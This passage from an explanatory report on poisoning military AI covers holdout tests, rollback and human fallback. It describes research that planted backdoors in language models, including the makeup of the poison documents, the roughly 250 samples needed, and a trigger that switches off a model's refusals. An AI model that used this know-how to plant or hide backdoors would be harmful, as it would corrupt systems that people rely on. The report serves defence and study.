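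Before the copy goes into service, the team can run it on a holdout set, a group of test cases kept apart from the training data. This catches poison that makes the system worse in general, but it is much less useful against a backdoor. If the trigger appears by chance in one episode out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 episodes has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it, and the team would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance. If the trigger never occurs naturally, no number of ordinary episodes will reveal it. The holdout set also needs stricter access control than the training data, since an attacker may falsify the test as well.

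Rollback restores an earlier version of the system after something goes wrong. It works only if the team still has a version from before the poisoning began and knows which one that is. A team that keeps eight weekly versions and discovers an attack that started ten weeks ago has no clean version to restore. Rollback also discards whatever the system has learned about real changes since the restored version. If the team then retrains on the same archive without finding the false records, it will poison the system again.

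A human fallback limits the damage while a poisoned system is still in use. A person may have to approve certain actions, as at Fort Knox, or take over when the system behaves strangely. Approval suits rare decisions with grave consequences, but it works less well for defending a network if an intruder can spread between machines faster than a person can read the alerts. People also lose skills they stop practising, so a fallback that nobody rehearses may not work when it is needed.

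These measures complement one another because they fail in different places, but an enemy can get past several of them at once just by behaving misleadingly in front of the sensors. Provenance checks, access control and encryption all protect accurate records, so they do not stop an enemy whose misleading behaviour is accurately recorded.

### Language models bought from outside

Armed forces can apply these protections to data they collect themselves. They have much less control over commercial language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of public text. The Pentagon now offers such models to its staff through GenAI.mil, a platform launched in December 2025 (Above the Law, 2025). Staff can use it for research, formatting documents and analysing video and images, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. A Pentagon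 strategy of January 2026 calls for giving three million civilian and military personnel access to leading American models at all classification levels.

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). It was the largest test at the time of poisoning during pretraining, when a language model learns from general text. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears.

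Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They measured the backdoor's success by comparing how unpredictable a model's text was with and without the trigger. The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 documents, but not with 100.

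Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor in either. Those documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. A buyer who allowed at most 0.001 per cent of the data to be poisoned would have rejected the smallest model's data and accepted the largest model's, although both models had the backdoor. A corruption budget stated as a percentage, as in several of the theorems described earlier, would therefore be misleading here.

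ExecutiveGov writes that 250 documents can introduce a backdoor into a language model "of any size", but Souly and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters. Gibberish output is easy to notice, and a backdoor that made a model quietly misreport one country's ship movements would be far more useful to an enemy, but might need more documents. Anthropic itself describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes.

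The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

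An organisation that adapts a commercial model with its own examples should probably worry more about another experiment by Souly and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned model behaved normally without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one, so it would have passed a holdout test. This attack requires access to a much smaller dataset, but they note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an enemy could infiltrate.

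### Telling an attack from a malfunction

Language models also make serious mistakes without any enemy involved. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept it.

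Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials found the mistake and called off the operation. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst had used.

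CNN's sources blamed the chatbot, and none of these accounts alleges that anyone tampered with its data. *The Data Is the Target* cites the episode while arguing that enemies will corrupt military data, but the episode is an example of AI error. An investigation into poisoning might still begin the same way, with officials finding a false answer that had grave consequences, because a poisoned model could have produced the same answer.

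Two strategic studies from 2026 consider this problem. RAND's European branch wrote one of them, *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (September 2026), for the British Foreign Office. It uses five scenarios to examine how attacks on military AI could affect relations between states. It finds that such attacks may favour offence over defence, and that states could miscalculate because the attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary malfunctions. A government might blame an enemy for a software fault, or dismiss a real attack as one.

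The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, takes a calmer view of the technology, concluding that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, though the consequences grow as armed forces depend on it more. It considers people the most vulnerable element, because they fall for phishing, have biases and lose skills as they delegate more to machines. It does agree with RAND that foreign interference can be hard to distinguish from system failure.

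The two positions are compatible, since a familiar kind of attack can still become more worthwhile for the attacker, but they suggest different priorities. The Atlantic Council recommends AI training for commanders and rehearsed backup systems. RAND also recommends backups, along with agreed red lines and channels for talking to adversaries in a crisis. The comparison with cyber risks works well for stolen passwords and edited logs. It works less well for the radio that misled a jammer without breaking into anything, although deceiving an enemy's sensors is much older than computers.

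Neither study measured how often attacks succeed, and their conclusions come from scenarios, interviews and expert discussion. An earlier RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), gives some reason to doubt that attackers have the advantage. It examined attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI and found many of them infeasible in practice, because the attacker would need too much knowledge or impractical access. Those were mostly evasion attacks, and poisoning may be easier where developers train on public data.

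Even good evidence may not settle whether an attack caused a particular failure. Suppose one failure in 50 results from an attack, and investigators find a pattern in the data that is five times as likely after an attack as after a malfunction. The chance of an attack rises from 2 per cent to only about 9 per cent. To calculate this for a real system, investigators need to know how often it fails without interference. SABER plans to measure baselines before its red team improves its attacks, which could supply some of those numbers for vehicles and drones. For learning network defenders, the closest equivalent is still the variation between training runs in a simulator.
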